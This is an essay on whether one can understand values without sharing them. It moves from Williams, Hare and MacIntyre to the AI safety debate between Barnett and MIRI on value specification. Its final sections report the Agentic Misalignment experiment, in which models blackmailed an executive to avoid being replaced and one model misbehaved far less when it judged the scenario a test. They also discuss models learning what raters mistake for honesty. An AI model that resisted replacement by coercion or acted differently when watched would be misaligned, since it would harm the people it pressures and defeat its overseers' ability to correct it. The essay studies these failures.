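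### An observer who does not share the values

Williams largely accepted McDowell's argument, but he denied that the outsider has to adopt the values. He described an insightful observer who can anticipate how people will apply a thick concept to new cases without sharing their outlook. The observer has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point", so he can't treat the concept as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. But he can report what the local people think, and even join in their discussions, without making the concept his own.

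An obvious objection is that if the observer agrees that the headman speaks truly when he calls a boy *F*, where *F* is one of the local concepts, the observer should be willing to call the boy *F* himself. Williams answers with an example of school slang. Suppose pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and everyone accepts that only members of the school may use the name. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can say that a pupil said so and that what the pupil said is true. Williams thinks thick concepts are a deeper example of the same thing. The observer understands the local concept but doesn't belong to the culture whose interests give it a point.

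Williams acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The outsider has another name for the building, but the observer may have no neutral term that covers exactly what the headman calls *F*, and may have to say "what they call *F*". Williams takes the observer's intelligent use of this phrase as evidence that he understands the concept.

Beliefs about magic are different because, Williams argues, they involve claims about what causes what, so an observer can conclude that the claims are false, however carefully the local people apply their own criteria. Phlogiston theory is like magic in this respect. Williams says that the life of a medieval samurai is no longer a real option for anyone, because the society that made it possible has gone. Phlogiston theory isn't a real option for a modern chemist either, but the reason is that it conflicts with what chemists know. The historian of samurai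 life and the historian of phlogiston therefore reject different things for different reasons, but both can understand what they reject.

### Moral words in inverted commas

In everyday speech, people can use a moral word without endorsing the judgment it usually expresses. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this the "inverted commas" use in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A guest who finds dinner-party etiquette ridiculous might tell a friend that he "ought" to bring wine, meaning only that his hosts' social circle expects it. He is referring to other people's evaluation without making one himself, even if his tone of voice doesn't mark the word. Similarly, a de dicto report describes someone's belief without endorsing it.

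Hare could easily explain how this works for thick concepts, because he thought their description and evaluation were separable. The historian would keep the description in "chaste" and drop the praise. If McDowell is right, there may be no independent description for her to keep, which would make this use of moral words harder to learn. But she could still use the word in inverted commas, as Williams's observer does, by imagining what the clergyman would praise.

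The same technique helps answer an argument by Philippa Foot. She held that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it is rude, and so has to accept an evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reply modelled on Hare's. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepted that a dance was an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd, and therefore bad. Many people accept that such a dance is an overt sexual display but deny that it is bad, without contradicting themselves. At most they have to agree that it is "lewd" in some neutral sense. It remains open whether they are denying that the dance is lewd or only refusing to use a word they dislike.

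Developers want a model to describe what people believed about phlogiston without asserting it as true, but they want this kind of separation only sometimes when the subject is values. A model that explains Victorian ideas of chastity should not apply them when it gives dating advice. But if it treated honesty only as something that "people call good", it could describe honesty perfectly and still lie whenever lying was useful.

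### Sceptics and believers

MacIntyre (1964), in *Is understanding religion compatible with believing?*, starts from a puzzle about religious disagreement. A sceptic and a believer have to understand each other in order to disagree. But MacIntyre thinks two people usually share a concept only if they agree about some of its central applications. They can disagree about others, but if they disagreed in every judgment that used the concept, they would not share it. It is then unclear how an atheist, who thinks nothing is divine or sacred, could share the believer's concepts.

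Taken strictly, this condition is too demanding. The historian denies that anything contains phlogiston, but she shares Kirwan's concept because they agree about what *would* count as phlogiston. Likewise, an atheist can agree with a believer about what a god would have to be like and which acts would be sins if one existed. MacIntyre's condition is much more plausible if such conditional judgments count.

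MacIntyre concluded that someone who properly understands modern Christianity can't believe it, because it has lost the social setting that once made sense of it. *Wittgensteinian Fideism* is closer to Williams's position. It accepts that understanding a religion deeply requires a participant's grasp of the way of life it belongs to, but argues that a person can have this grasp and still reject the religion.

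These arguments allow for understanding values without sharing them, as does Williamson's point that people who refuse to draw racist inferences can still understand racist words. But they suggest that this understanding takes more than a list of neutral facts. To understand human values, a model would need to represent what people care about, and why, in enough detail to anticipate their judgments about new situations, though it would not have to care about the same things.

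### The genie that knows but doesn't care

AI safety researchers disagree about how reassuring a model's understanding of human values should be. Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) argues that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant, but that this knowledge alone would not make it safe. The programmers have to give the machine its goals at the start, when neither they nor the machine can state human values precisely. If they make a mistake, the machine may later understand exactly what they wanted and still pursue the goals it has. Telling it to do what they mean doesn't avoid the problem, because they would have to build that goal into the early machine correctly too.

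Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. One of MIRI's research agendas illustrates the point with contraception. Figuratively, natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasant only for the sake of reproduction. People who learn this understand the process that made them, but they have no wish to serve its ends and don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

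Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that knowing and caring are different. He argues that there is a third thing between them, which people on both sides tend to overlook:

- *Understanding:* the system can work out what people value.
- *Specification:* people have an explicit function that they can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones.
- *Motivation:* the system acts to bring about good outcomes.

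A system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone does not provide a specification of those values. Barnett claims that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, did provide something close to one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, in plain language that anyone could check, and he judged that it distinguished good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He said explicitly that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about human values.

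Barnett thinks this matters because MIRI had described specification as a serious difficulty in its own right. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish is granted in a way that doesn't help her. The wish left out that she should be alive and unhurt, along with much else that the wisher valued. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. GPT-4 could easily list those things, so Barnett concludes that MIRI should consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend, easier than it once did.

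### The replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood what the stories were for. He had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict which outcomes people would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered, he argued, because all of it has to get into what the system *prefers*, and nobody has a reliable way of putting even something simple there, a problem that better predictions do little to solve.

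Another commenter restated the dispute as a question of how much information it takes to specify human values, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. MIRI's side held that human values are a small target, which developers are unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett's side answered that a short piece of code can now point to the target by asking GPT what is good. One critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and would not know the details of the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it.

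A more serious objection is that knowledge also makes bad goals easier to specify. One commenter argued that the simplicity of the intended goal matters only relative to other goals that would do equally well in training. A model with a good concept of honesty probably also has a good concept of what human raters mistake for honesty. If raters reward its answers, either concept could end up guiding its behaviour, and a better understanding of people would not favour honesty.

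A specification might also fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores best under it. Suppose a system searches through a million plans, of which 100 are excellent. A model scores them, giving top marks to all the excellent plans and, by mistake, to one in every thousand of the others. An error rate of 0.1% would be impressive on an ethics exam. But about 1,000 bad or mediocre plans now have top marks too, so a system that picks at random among the top-scoring plans chooses wrongly about 91% of the time. An average person's judgment might therefore be good enough for answering questions and still be a poor target for optimisation. Barnett replies that MIRI's earlier stories were about ordinary human judgments, such as wanting one's mother unhurt, and that it is unreasonable to demand a much higher standard now.

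Both sides accept that models can understand human values without caring about them, and neither claims that GPT-4's answers prove that it cares. They disagree about whether specifying human values was ever a large part of the alignment problem. Barnett thinks it was, and that the problem is now smaller because language models have nearly solved that part. Yudkowsky and Bensinger think almost all of the difficulty lies in reliably giving a system any chosen goal, so a model that can describe the right goal is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved. Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence. One reply was that developers could make systems reason in written language, which people can read.

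The disagreement is partly about what MIRI's researchers used to believe, and their old talks and papers can settle only that part. It is also about evidence. One of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Its answers to ethical questions can't settle this, since a system that merely understood human values would give the same answers as one that shared them, so its conduct is better evidence.

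### Knowing that an act is wrong and doing it anyway

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, models had to act rather than answer questions about ethics. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The firm's new direction also conflicts with the goal in the model's instructions. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail the executive.

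With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models sent the threat after writing in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, so they had evidently worked out what people would think of the act.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, and the models date from 2025. A model might also have treated the emails as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next event. The researchers also ran a version in which they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 7% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test.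 This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it thought the scenario was fiction, though a model can also write "this is real" as part of a role.

If a system understands that people condemn blackmail and blackmails someone anyway, it understands the value without being committed to it. A few clear cases like this would refute the claim that understanding a value guarantees commitment to it. Researchers need to know only that the model had this understanding when it acted, so its written reasoning matters more here than a high score on a separate ethics test.

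The opposite result would be harder to interpret. If a model describes honesty accurately and always acts honestly, its understanding might have made it honest. But developers also reward chatbots for honest answers, and that training can improve what a model says about honesty, so the training might have produced both the accurate description and the honest behavior.

Understanding human values could still help the training work. Developers often build the *reward model*, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, from a language model that has already learned a great deal about people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but suggests that acquiring such concepts early may matter. The model already has the concept of honesty when training begins to shape what it does, so training can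 use it.

Researchers could test these possibilities by varying reward and understanding separately. They could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for honesty and the other for successful lies, and then ask both what people consider honest. If the copies answered equally well but behaved differently, the reward would explain the difference. Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice makes a model misbehave on other subjects, already suggests that training can change a model's behaviour without teaching it anything new about what people value. The researchers could also give the same reward for honesty to models that understand it to different degrees, and see which stay honest in situations the training did not cover. If the models that understood honesty better stayed honest, and the others learned only to avoid the particular lies that had reduced their reward,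 understanding would have contributed to the commitment to honesty without being enough to produce it.
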